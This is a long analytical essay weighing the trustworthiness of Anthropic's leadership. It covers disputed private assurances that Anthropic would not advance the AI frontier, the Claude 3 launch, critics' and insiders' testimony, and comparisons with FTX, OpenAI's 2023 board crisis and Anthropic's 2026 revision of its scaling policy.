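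Other parts of the post require the reader to trust Samin. He keeps his sources confidential for most of the new information, though he says he reviewed supporting documents in some cases. For example, he reports that in December 2024 Clark tried to push Congressman Jay Obernolte towards a federal law overriding state AI laws. One commenter found this impossible to assess without knowing what Obernolte already wanted, since Clark might have been responding to the congressman's own plans. Samin also quoted an Anthropic employee from a private conversation. After a reader pointed out that the words were another person's recollection of what the employee had said, he deleted the quotation and apologised.

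Anthropic could settle some of these questions by publishing more. Samin thinks the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust may be unable to dismiss the chief executive, but this depends on an investors' agreement that isn't public. An older post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, asked the company to publish the Trust's governing agreement, explain how the Trust's powers could change and promise to announce any changes. It didn't claim that a more powerful Trust would necessarily be better.

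Samin bases his main conclusion on how Anthropic's leaders have changed their minds. He argues that these changes would look like a random walk if the leaders were simply learning, but that they consistently move towards a less responsible Anthropic.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the changes had separate causes. If a company revised six policies for six unrelated reasons, and each revision was as likely to tighten a policy as to loosen it, all six would loosen only one time in 64. But all six changes could have come from one lesson, such as Karnofsky's view that rigid promises age badly when AI changes quickly, and then six looser policies are hardly more surprising than one. A critic compiling a list is also more likely to notice the policies that got looser, so a fair test would start with every change the company had made.

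In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, Samin gives little weight to the good intentions of Anthropic's staff. He compares Anthropic's appeal to safety-minded recruits with how OpenAI's non-profit structure once attracted talent. He grants that some people at Anthropic do very useful safety work, but says that dozens of people who wouldn't work on capabilities at OpenAI or Google DeepMind do so at Anthropic.

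In one exchange, someone appealed to trust in Anthropic's employees, who presumably don't want OpenAI's AI to kill them. Samin asked what difference it would make to be killed by Anthropic's AI instead. His objection holds if the two companies are about equally likely to cause a catastrophe. That depends on how competent and cautious each company is, and the employees' wish to stay alive is weak evidence of either.

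### What readers made of the post

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Samin had gathered a lot of evidence of shady behaviour and that it was worth having in one place. But he thought Samin was mainly trying to lower trust in Anthropic, when he should have been trying to understand what was going on there. Leaders sometimes need to change their minds, and Ngo wanted to know how far that explained the gaps between their words and actions. He also complained that "untrustworthy" means little without a comparison, whether with other labs, other companies or people in general.

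Samin wrote that Anthropic was now basically as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. Ngo pointed out that the two companies might divide their staff, computing power or executives' time very differently, and that he couldn't tell whether Samin knew if they did. He advised readers to treat Samin's post as a set of links and ignore most of the narrative. Ngo disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares and that he was friends with people Samin had criticised elsewhere.

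Samin offered to correct any factual errors, and he defended adding so much interpretation. Employees who are sure that each incident has an innocent explanation are unlikely to ask what kind of company would need so many explanations, and he wanted to make them ask. This is a good reason to put the incidents side by side, because ten independent explanations that are each 90% likely to be true have about a 35% chance of all being true.

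In another reply, Samin said he hoped the post would somewhat reduce trust in Clark and Dario Amodei, so Ngo was right about one of Samin's aims. Readers who don't share that aim can still compare two versions of the RSP.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied that he had a lot of non-public information pointing in very different directions, and that several of the citations came from people he knew had lied about the company. He rejected Samin's claims that Anthropic had tried to kill SB 1047 and that only internal pressure had made it behave better than its competitors. He also said he keeps a written list of red lines that, if crossed, would make him resign in protest.

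One reader objected that comments like these often contain nothing an outsider can evaluate, so they amount to a request for deference. The reader didn't mind such requests but wanted him to make them openly. Another reader asked whether people could infer from his not resigning that he knew of no substantial lie by the leaders. Publishing the red lines would help, because outsiders could then see whether the company had crossed one.

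Hatfield-Dodds had also written that most people he talks to think things would be worse without Anthropic, "including MIRI employees". One of their colleagues asked him to change this to "some" MIRI employees, because the colleague had more than once traced a claim that MIRI endorsed something to a missing qualifier. Someone who heard the original claim from a friend of a friend would have had no reason to suspect that a word was missing.

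Another commenter thought it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were running a coordinated deception, partly because the company employs so many people of the kind who left OpenAI in protest. The commenter suggested instead that the leaders mean well but have biased beliefs and describe events in self-serving ways without feeling that they are deceiving anyone, and that some things go wrong because the organisation is large. Samin said this was closer to his view than a choice between a faithful company and a deceitful one. If this explanation is correct, friends who vouch for the leaders' intentions are right, but the company may still do what Samin fears.

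### The facts in dispute

These writers and Karnofsky disagree partly about values, and partly about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. They also differ on several narrower questions of fact:

- **Accuracy of past assurances.** How often did Anthropic's leaders do what they had said they would do, and when they changed course, did they admit it? Samin thinks the record is damning, while Karnofsky thinks the company's whole record compares well with its competitors'.
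- **The leaders' freedom to act.** How much can they decide when investors, competitors and governments push the other way? Karnofsky's bet on the people in charge needs them to have a good deal of freedom, and Brangus doubts that any individual has much.
- **Automatic loyalty.** How many employees would vouch for the company whatever it did? The case for a heavy discount assumes that many would.
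- **Independent knowledge.** How much do employees know that they didn't learn from the leaders? Shlegeris, if the comment is his, suspects that many rely too heavily on what the leaders tell them.
- **Influence from below.** Has pressure from staff changed what Anthropic does? Samin credits it with improving the company's behaviour on SB 1047, and Hatfield-Dodds denies his account.
- **Response to ambiguous danger.** What evidence would persuade the leaders to stop building more powerful models, and would they be likely to get it in time?

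## Private assurances that Anthropic would not advance the frontier

Before 2024, many people in the AI safety community believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, which they mostly took to mean that it would not release a model clearly better than its competitors' best. Some got this belief from private conversations with the company's leaders or staff. After Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as better than its peers, people who had relied on the assurance began asking one another who had actually heard it, and in what words. This assurance has drawn more public testimony than any other.

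### What people had to go on before 2024

The assurance mattered because a better model from one company pushes the others to hurry. Anthropic's founders said they needed powerful models for safety research, since some dangers might appear only in large models and some safety methods work only on them. This didn't settle what the company would do with such models. One early statement, quoted in Samin's post about the company, was that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building far bigger models than other organisations, and should work with models "reasonably close to state of the art".

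Anthropic's behaviour fitted these assurances at first. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for safety research. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Holding back a model it could have released is decent evidence of restraint.

In a leaked pitch deck for investors, however, Anthropic said that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A commenter who quoted this line thought the most straightforward reading was that Anthropic was racing.

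In September 2023 Anthropic published its RSP, which does not prohibit releasing the best model in the world if the required safeguards are in place. At least one person who already believed Anthropic had promised to hold back read the RSP without noticing any conflict.

### How far Claude 3 moved the frontier

Anthropic announced that Claude 3 "sets new industry benchmarks" and that its largest version, Opus, led "the frontier of general intelligence". The company also wrote that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Readers of *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, noticed that this didn't sound like a company trying to stay slightly behind the frontier.

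The test scores were less dramatic than the announcement. Understanding AI's *Claude 3*, an independent review that still called the model "the real deal", reported that Opus scored 86.8% on a standard exam of undergraduate-level knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4. For most tests, Anthropic had compared Opus with the original GPT-4, then a year old, and acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version. The LessWrong post collected those scores, and the newer GPT-4 beat Opus on every test with scores for both. Opus probably led on very hard graduate-level science questions, but nobody had published a score on those for the newer GPT-4. A commenter who tested both models on 267 word puzzles got 31.0 for the newer GPT-4 and 27.3 for Opus.

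People who used Opus for real work were more impressed. One commenter, who had written that Claude 3 didn't substantially advance the frontier, said after a full day of using Opus that it was noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning, so it probably advanced the frontier at least a little.

Whether a launch like this breaks a promise depends on how the promise was worded. It would break a promise not to advance the frontier at all, but it might well be consistent with a promise not to advance it "meaningfully", and it would be consistent with a promise to stay on the frontier.

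One critic thought it hardly mattered whether Claude 3 outperformed its peers on benchmarks, because if it didn't, Anthropic's announcement was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had misled people earlier. In the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a later LessWrong post, one person was willing to discount the announcement as ordinary exaggeration, because marketing departments often make claims that a company's leaders and technical staff don't believe. Oliver Habryka apparently replied that nobody can hold an organisation to its commitments if its public statements don't count as evidence of what it is doing. He added that he had taken OpenAI's boast about GPT-4 being its most aligned model as a sign that OpenAI deeply misunderstands alignment, and that this had helped him predict the company's behaviour.

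The post defended the launch on other grounds, arguing that a strong competitor takes some of the investment that would otherwise go to OpenAI. Commenters replied that this missed the complaint. In an informal poll, most respondents had said they didn't think releasing Claude 3 increased the risk from AI. The critics were bothered that Anthropic seemed to have told people one thing and done another.

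### Who heard it from Amodei

Two named people have publicly described what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told them himself.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic and is the main funder behind Open Philanthropy. He reported that Amodei had left him believing in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". A LessWrong user who saw his original post says it has since been taken down, so people now work from quotations. Nobody in the discussion could say when the conversation took place, though one commenter asked whether it was before or after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The date matters because a commitment from 2021 could have lapsed when the company's strategy changed, whereas one from late 2023 would have contradicted the strategy Anthropic had just published.

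Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for his essays on scaling up AI models, said that he spent a while talking with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. He came away thinking that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give the public access only to second-best ones. It would wait for someone else to release a better model and then catch up, so that it could stay relevant without contributing to a race.

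Gwern's account is more useful than Moskovitz's in one respect, because it separates the models Anthropic would train from the models it would release. But Gwern was recalling a conversation from about seventeen months earlier, after reading what Moskovitz had said, and he described his impression as the one "everyone else seems to have". He didn't quote Amodei. He called what he had heard a policy, and even Samin, who is harsh about Anthropic's leaders, says it is unclear whether Gwern took it as a commitment.

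Gwern also pointed out that Anthropic's first two public models were consistent with the policy, since Claude 2 was still substantially weaker than GPT-4. This adds little evidence, because a company that had tried and failed to beat GPT-4 would have released the same models.

The two reports lend each other some support as evidence that Amodei was giving people this impression. They are not independent evidence that Anthropic would really hold back, because they have a shared source: both men were passing on Amodei's description of his own plans. Ten more people with the same story would strengthen the case that he told it, but would add almost nothing to the case that the company would act accordingly.

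Even on the first question, agreement between two people is weaker evidence if many others had similar talks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who discussed strategy with Amodei had a 10% chance of mistaking a leaning for a firm policy. The chance that at least two people misheard him would be about 8% if five people had such talks and about 61% if twenty did. Outsiders don't know how many people had these talks, and someone who came away with no particular impression has little reason to post about it.

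### Reports at second hand

The other reports are less direct. One commenter on the launch had heard statements like "We won't advance the state of the art" from people who worked at Anthropic or were close to it, but had never asked about specifics. Zvi (2024), a blogger who follows AI closely, recalled in his review *On Claude 3.0* hearing many times that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, but he couldn't find a source. He thought that Anthropic might be keeping to its exact words, but that it had put a lot of effort into implying something it didn't mean.

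One of the sharpest critics in the launch discussion conceded that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had never publicly promised not to advance the frontier. People believed it would not because of word of mouth and some vague statements by Amodei. The belief still spread widely. Gwern recalled that a paper co-written by Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, mentioned in passing that Anthropic had refrained from pushing the frontier the way OpenAI had. According to Gwern, this remark prompted Sam Altman's attempt to remove her.

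In 2025, Samin wrote that Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which had also invested in Anthropic, came away with the same impression as Moskovitz. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had made the promise to many people, including prospective employees, and that some of them now think Amodei went back on it. Samin doesn't identify his sources for this, so readers can't tell how many separate people it came from.

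### What Anthropic's staff remember

Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic in 2023, is the most forthcoming insider on the other side. In the launch discussion he wrote that, when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before he joined, he never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. He described that strategy as an "amorphous" plan to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. By 2024, he said, the strategy was more definite because Anthropic would scale and deploy only within the limits of its RSP.

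In the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, he wrote that he had been closely involved in the community since before Anthropic existed and had regularly talked to many of its senior staff before he joined. None of them had ever told him that Anthropic would not advance the frontier. He could remember only one mention of such a promise before the launch, from someone outside Anthropic who had heard it from another outsider. He accepted that the rumour existed, but denied that everyone knew about it or that senior staff were regularly repeating it.

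Another participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently told them that it was widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined. The employee didn't want to be quoted publicly, so the participant sent Hubinger the exact words privately. Hubinger answered that the information wasn't new to him and that he didn't think the participant had described it accurately. He was very confident that the widespread talk in 2022 had been about releasing models carefully, which he had always understood as general thinking about strategy.

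Readers therefore have two summaries of a quotation they can't see. Both people had read the same sentence, so they disagreed about how to interpret it. Others could have judged whether it sounded like a promise or was vague enough to support both readings if the employee had let it be published anonymously. The employee may have had good reasons to refuse, but the refusal left the most relevant inside testimony in the dispute of little use to anyone except the two people who had read it.

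Hubinger's testimony is strong evidence against a promise that everyone at Anthropic knew about, but weak evidence against a private assurance to Moskovitz. If senior staff had regularly made this promise, someone who talked to them as often as he did would almost certainly have heard it. Suppose he had a 10% chance of missing it, and would certainly have heard nothing from them if they had never made it. An outsider who began at 50% should then drop to about 9%. But if Amodei gave the assurance only to a few backers and confidants, Hubinger might well have missed it. If his chance of missing it was 60%, the outsider should drop only to about 38%.

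Hubinger was also answering a slightly different claim from the one Gwern reported. He denied that Anthropic had a strategy to "never advance the state of the art". Gwern had reported that the company would push the frontier in its own laboratory and be careful about releases, which is fairly close to Hubinger's description.

Hubinger's position gave him a way to find out more, but an insider's access is much less useful to outsiders when the insider doesn't think their question is worth asking. One participant recalled privately asking him to get better confirmation, which he hadn't been interested in doing at the time, and asked whether he had since followed up with Anthropic's leaders about what they had promised to whom. Hubinger answered that people had honestly misunderstood one another and that a "game of telephone" had then distorted the story. He thought such mix-ups were bound to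 happen occasionally, and this one didn't worry him much. Someone else, having talked to more people, offered to bet heavily against his explanation.

Some of his colleagues seem to have felt the same way. At a social event after the launch, a LessWrong writer told several Anthropic employees what Moskovitz believed. Some replied that the company had never explicitly committed to this, though it might have been generally trying to do it a couple of years earlier. The group agreed that it was a bit odd and changed the subject, which the writer later regretted.

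### Was it a promise?

The harshest explanation is that Amodei made a promise and Anthropic broke it. Moskovitz's use of the word "commitment" supports this. So does a critic's report that several employees seemed to consider themselves "no longer bound" by an earlier commitment, which suggests that it had once bound them. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has provided a record of Amodei's exact words.

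People often make promises they are unlikely to keep, so doubts about whether Anthropic could avoid advancing the frontier don't show that it never promised to. One commenter found the idea of such a promise implausible because hardly any company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment could keep it for long, and another inferred that Anthropic probably never made it. The promise would have looked easier to keep before ChatGPT. One critic, who had always expected Anthropic to break it, said that early investors and collaborators believed in it at a time when an all-out commercial race seemed avoidable.

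The pitch deck makes the accusation more serious. One commenter argued that if Amodei told investors he hoped for an unbeatable lead and told Moskovitz he would avoid any meaningful lead, then either the investors or Moskovitz heard something false. Gwern saw no direct contradiction. He imagined a market in which Anthropic and one competitor keep stronger models in reserve, and nobody else spends $10 billion on catching up because either company could respond by releasing a better model. Anthropic could then be too far ahead for newcomers to catch while still letting its main rival release first.

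Gwern's critic doubted that anyone would raise billions of dollars by promising never to sell a better product than the market leader. Gwern's reply apparently referred to OpenAI, which raised huge sums while telling investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors do, then, sometimes accept peculiar terms. But his reconciliation works only if the pitch deck's "anyone" excludes OpenAI, which is an awkward reading of a document meant to win over investors.

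A milder explanation is that Amodei described a plan that his listeners took as a promise. This accounts for more of the evidence than any other single explanation. It fits Gwern's word "policy", Hubinger's memory of general thoughts about strategy, employees' memories of something the company was trying to do, and the decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022. It also explains how honest people could leave similar conversations with different impressions, because "we don't want to push the frontier" can express either a preference or a commitment.

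It doesn't clear Amodei completely. Moskovitz was an investor and a major funder of the field, so any reassurance about strategy was likely to affect his decisions. Amodei therefore had reason to tell him plainly whether the plan was binding.

### Why nobody corrected the impression

The plan may also have changed. One commenter inferred from public information that until about mid-2022 Anthropic intended to stay at the frontier without advancing it much, and that it dropped the idea in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because ChatGPT had started a race. Gwern's conversation fits this account well if the intention lasted a few months longer. Hubinger's statement that the RSP replaced a vaguer strategy also fits. Anthropic could easily defend such a change, since a company that holds back while its competitors don't may only make itself irrelevant.

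Anthropic never announced a change to its old stance against advancing the frontier. A critic who had believed in that stance read the RSP as a plan to scale responsibly "to the extent that we scale at all", and only saw with hindsight that the wording allowed Anthropic to lead. The critic suspected that the stance had been so informal that nobody at the company felt the need to retract it. That may be true, but people had given Anthropic money, work and support partly because of the stance.

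A rumour that lost its conditions as it spread would explain a different part of the story. Gwern's version concerns public releases, allows Anthropic to train frontier models, and lets it catch up once somebody else has moved. Without those conditions it becomes "Anthropic won't advance the state of the art", which is roughly what the second-hand witnesses remember. Hubinger heard the claim only once, at third hand and from outside the company, as we would expect with a rumour. But a rumour can't explain what Moskovitz and Gwern reported, because their accounts are first-hand.

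The remaining explanation is that Anthropic benefited from a misunderstanding and didn't correct it. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* wrote that staff might have spread the false idea, known that people believed it and let it stand because it helped the company, or been unaware that many people believed it. Hubinger's testimony suggests that at least some of them were unaware. But an employee had reportedly called the idea widespread in 2022, and several others recognised a version of it when the subject came up, so some people at Anthropic probably knew what outsiders thought. How many knew, and whether Amodei was one of them, isn't public.

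The benefit to the company is easier to establish. One commenter thought Amodei's public statements were fairly clear, and closer to "stay on the frontier" than to staying behind it, but still agreed that Anthropic had benefited from the impression among effective altruists that it would stay behind. Engineers who worry about AI are more willing to join a company that they don't think is racing.

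After March 2024 Anthropic could no longer have been unaware of the questions about its commitments, because people had asked publicly and some of its own employees were taking part in the argument. Participants complained that the company still hadn't clarified those commitments one way or the other. Hubinger and others spoke for themselves, not for the company. In late 2025 Samin was still calling on Anthropic either to say that its policy had changed or to explain how its releases were compatible with the old one.

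Amodei has publicly answered unwelcome claims about what he said in private. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei had expressed great confidence in Anthropic's position at the front of the field. Amodei, who rarely posts on X, responded there at length, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Baker's evidence had the same weakness as the frontier rumour, because his sources may all have been repeating one conversation. The two cases aren't fully comparable, since a popular podcast reaches far more people than a forum, and Anthropic was far more prominent by 2026. Still, companies have more reason to correct a damaging story than a flattering one, so outsiders can't infer that a flattering story is true because it went uncorrected.

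The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. Amodei probably described a real intention about releases, firmly enough that at least two well-informed listeners thought it was settled. Other people repeated it without the conditions. The intention then weakened or disappeared, probably around the time of ChatGPT, and nobody told the people who had relied on it. Deliberate deception from the start is possible, but there is little published evidence for it. There is much stronger evidence that Anthropic failed to correct the impression after the launch.

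The commenter who appears to be Buck Shlegeris later concluded that the leaders were either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behavior. His conclusion deserves some extra weight because he approved of the outcome, so he had less reason than most to invent a complaint about how it came about.

The LessWrong writer from the social event thought that outsiders needn't choose between most of these explanations, because people should be more sceptical of Amodei's next reassurance whether he lied, chose reassuring words that committed him to nothing, communicated carelessly or confused himself. The writer was thinking partly of the employees, who had described meetings where they found his answers to hard questions compelling. Their feeling reassured is poor evidence if he is good at reassuring clever people.

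This is right about private reassurance, but the explanations have different implications for written commitments. A leader who knowingly lied to an investor might also lie in a policy document, while one who talked loosely about his plans and later changed them could still be careful about what he signs.

### What a dated record would have settled

Moskovitz or Gwern could have emailed Amodei on the evening of their conversation: "You said today that Anthropic won't release a model that is clearly better than anything the public can already use. Is that a commitment or your current plan? Does it cover models you train but don't release? Will you tell me if it changes?"

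A reply would have answered most of what people argued about in 2024, and even the lack of one would have been informative. A reply would have established when the assurance was given, and so whether that was before ChatGPT and before the RSP. Its wording would have shown whether Amodei was making a promise or describing a plan, and whether he meant training or release. If he had agreed to report changes, his later silence would have been a clear breach, and if he had called it only a plan, Moskovitz would have known not to count on it.

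People rarely email friends or founders they admire to ask for written confirmation, because the request can look like an accusation. The conversations were also private, so no one compared notes until the model was on sale. Gwern disclosed his only because Moskovitz had already spoken and the issue had become "a major policy concern". If the two had compared notes in 2022, they might have found that they remembered the conditions differently, and they could still have asked Amodei which of them was right. One participant in the launch discussion, who had reportedly been sharing technical ideas with Anthropic, decided to stop for a while and see how things worked out.

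An email wouldn't have shown whether Amodei meant what he wrote, or whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier "meaningfully". The second problem also affects published policies. The commenter who listed the three possibilities worried that the RSP could produce the same quarrel. Readers might expect Anthropic to pause when a model reaches a certain danger level, and the company might answer that its leaders consider the existing safeguards sufficient and that the policy allows them to decide. Nobody would have lied, but Anthropic would again have benefited from seeming more cautious than it was. The commenter wanted labs to make specific statements that events could prove false, and to look for misunderstandings instead of waiting for complaints. For the frontier assurance, a specific statement could have been a list of public tests on which Anthropic would not release a model that beat the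 best one already on sale.

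## What insiders' confidence predicted at FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody wrote down what Dario Amodei said about the frontier, which is partly why people still argue about whether he kept his word. Three other cases are better documented: the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the fight over who should run OpenAI, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. In each case some people vouched and others warned, and we can now compare what both groups said with what happened.

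### The people who vouched for Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, came from the same circles as much of the AI safety community. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and the best-known leader of effective altruism, met him in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT, and persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away. In the autumn of 2017 Bankman-Fried started a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

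TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* is the fullest account of what followed. It drew on documents from the period and interviews with seven people. Alameda's first money came from two donors in the effective altruism movement. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of ether, a cryptocurrency. TIME's sources said that without such donors, the firm would have needed months to raise a similar sum and would never have got such good terms. Almost everyone who joined early on was also an effective altruist.

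Bankman-Fried started FTX in the spring of 2019, and MacAskill continued to support him. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, who he said might want to take part in the purchase. Musk asked by text whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, adding that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well.

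FTX went bankrupt that November, and more than $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

MacAskill had answered a question about reliability with a statement about aims. Both men may have been sincere about those aims, since prosecutors alleged that some of the stolen money went to charity. But anyone considering doing business with Bankman-Fried needed to know whether he kept honest books, and the people who knew about his bookkeeping had left Alameda four years earlier.

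### What the people who left Alameda said

By early 2018 Alameda's managers could not say how much money the firm had. Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer there, told TIME that Alameda had no clear record of its trades and that Bankman-Fried treated the firm's own capital and its trading capital as one pool. Some executives believed he had agreed to hold 40% of the firm and then registered himself as its only owner.

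In April 2018 four of them confronted him in a conference room. In their planning document, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out, and he refused the next day. The rest of the management team then resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

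Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, to Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's charitable fund, and to Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. Senior effective altruists argued over whether Bankman-Fried should stay on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He left the board in 2019. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* made the dispute public soon after FTX's bankruptcy.

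The warnings were accurate about how Bankman-Fried ran a company. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told Congress that he had never seen such an utter failure of corporate controls. US regulators alleged that FTX had made no meaningful distinction between its customers' funds and Alameda's, much like the single pool that Bouscal described. But nobody in 2018 claimed to have seen a specific crime, prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, and none of the people who left foresaw anything on that scale.

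Memories tend to become more definite after a scandal, so the planning document and the emails from the time deserve the most weight. Bouscal's recollection that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side" on a phone call deserves less. She wasn't on the call, but was waiting in an airport with Mac Aulay, a close friend and former partner, who was on it. MacAskill declined to discuss any of it while an investigation was under way.

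Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had commissioned that investigation. It later announced that the investigators had found no evidence that anyone there had known about the criminal fraud, and it published few details. The finding is reassuring, but the 2018 warnings hadn't raised the question of who knew about the fraud. The announcement didn't settle whether the leaders should have kept promoting a man whose whole management team had called him dishonest.

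### Why the warnings did not travel

People familiar with the discussions told TIME that leaders played the complaints down as ordinary start-up squabbles or "he said-she said". One email describes MacAskill dismissing them as rumour. But the rest of the management sided with the woman in the dispute, and half the staff had walked out. The leaders' response might have been fair if they had only had two people's conflicting accounts.

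Some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at the Centre for Effective Altruism. This is a drawback of judging testimony by its source, which is otherwise good practice. Even a listener who gave her word no weight could have asked the other people who resigned.

Bankman-Fried's standing kept others quiet. One early employee who had seen his behaviour said nothing, and told TIME that his closeness to MacAskill discouraged people who hoped to work in the movement later. Another, who did speak up, recalled Bankman-Fried saying that MacAskill and Karnofsky would take his word over theirs. If that is right, the endorsements were partly responsible for the shortage of criticism. An outsider in 2022 would have heard MacAskill's praise and very little from the people who had left, and might reasonably have taken the quiet as a good sign. (Money mattered too.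 FTX's fund gave more than $160 million to the movement's causes in under nine months.)

MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for nine years when he vouched for him to Musk. The managers who resigned had worked under Bankman-Fried for only months, but they had tried to reconcile his accounts and so learned more about him than MacAskill had. A friend at an AI lab may be in either position, so it's worth asking whether they have checked the lab's conduct themselves or just know its leaders well.

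### OpenAI's promises and the vote to remove Altman

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity without needing to make a financial return. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building human-level AI first. People in the safety community relied on these promises. Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million in 2017, when Karnofsky joined the board.

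OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped investor returns in 2019. In 2025 it turned that arm into a more conventional company, in which the non-profit holds roughly a quarter of the shares and keeps formal control. Rob Wiblin told Karnofsky in the 80,000 Hours interview that OpenAI had somewhat lived up to perhaps 40% of its early promises. He didn't list them, so the figure is a rough impression, but it seems about right to say the promises were partly kept. The non-profit still appoints the company's board, but it no longer protects the company from investors in the way early supporters expected.

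The clearest test of that structure came on 17 November 2023, when four of the board's six members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying, with almost no detail, that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. He returned within the week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

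Although more than nine in ten employees signed the letter supporting Altman, their 700 signatures are very weak evidence about whether he had been honest with the board. The directors were complaining about what Altman had told them, and most employees had never attended a board meeting. In their letter, employees objected that the board had offered no written evidence for its accusations. They also knew that the company was doing extremely well under Altman and that removing him might wreck it, along with their jobs and shares. They had these reasons to sign whether or not he had been honest with the board.

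At least two people who had supplied evidence against Altman signed the letter demanding his return. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman three days before signing. Another was Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. In 2025 Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati.

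The same testimony weakens the board's position, however. If much of the memo came from one executive, four directors who agreed with one another were partly relying on the same source. Sutskever conceded that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people involved. Helen Toner, another of the four, gave examples in 2024 that didn't depend on the memo. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

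OpenAI hired a law firm to review the affair. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the company's finances, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell how the firm weighed Toner's examples. The directors appear to have had real grounds to complain about Altman's candour, but to have handled the matter badly. The staff's fear that the company would fall apart without Altman was never tested, because he came back.

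### The safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team.

When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had taken second place to appealing products and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. Half a dozen people then told Fortune that the team had never received the share it was promised. Their accounts are good support for his, although some of them may have been on the same team and sharing the same frustration. After the board fired Altman six months earlier, Leike had publicly called for it to resign. In that respect he is a better witness than most critics, because he was not an old opponent of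 Altman looking for a reason to criticize him.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it got close to human-level AI. He was predicting how the company would act at a moment that may not have come yet, and nobody can fairly judge whether he was right until it has. Leike, by contrast, was mostly describing what had already happened to his team, which other people could confirm.

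Together, the departures count against the confidence that many safety-minded people had in OpenAI. The 20% promise was specific, public and less than a year old, and the team's leaders were in the best position to know whether the company was keeping it.

### What Anthropic's staff had said about the pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was meant to be a firmer assurance than a founder's word. The first version, from 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a model's release whenever it was able to build a model but could not yet meet the safeguards for that model's level.

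Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The new, more flexible policy keeps the old safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself now promises to publish Risk Reports on how dangerous its models are and a Roadmap of its safety goals. Its commitment to pause now applies only when it is ahead of its competitors.

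In the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Oliver Habryka described conversations he had had over several years with Anthropic employees about the company's promises. He wrote that on more than a dozen occasions, employees compared the RSP to Odysseus being tied to the mast, meaning that it would stop the company from giving in to temptation later. When he asked whether Anthropic had broken an earlier assurance about the frontier, they said that assurance was vague, unlike the RSP, and told him to hold the company to the RSP's thresholds.

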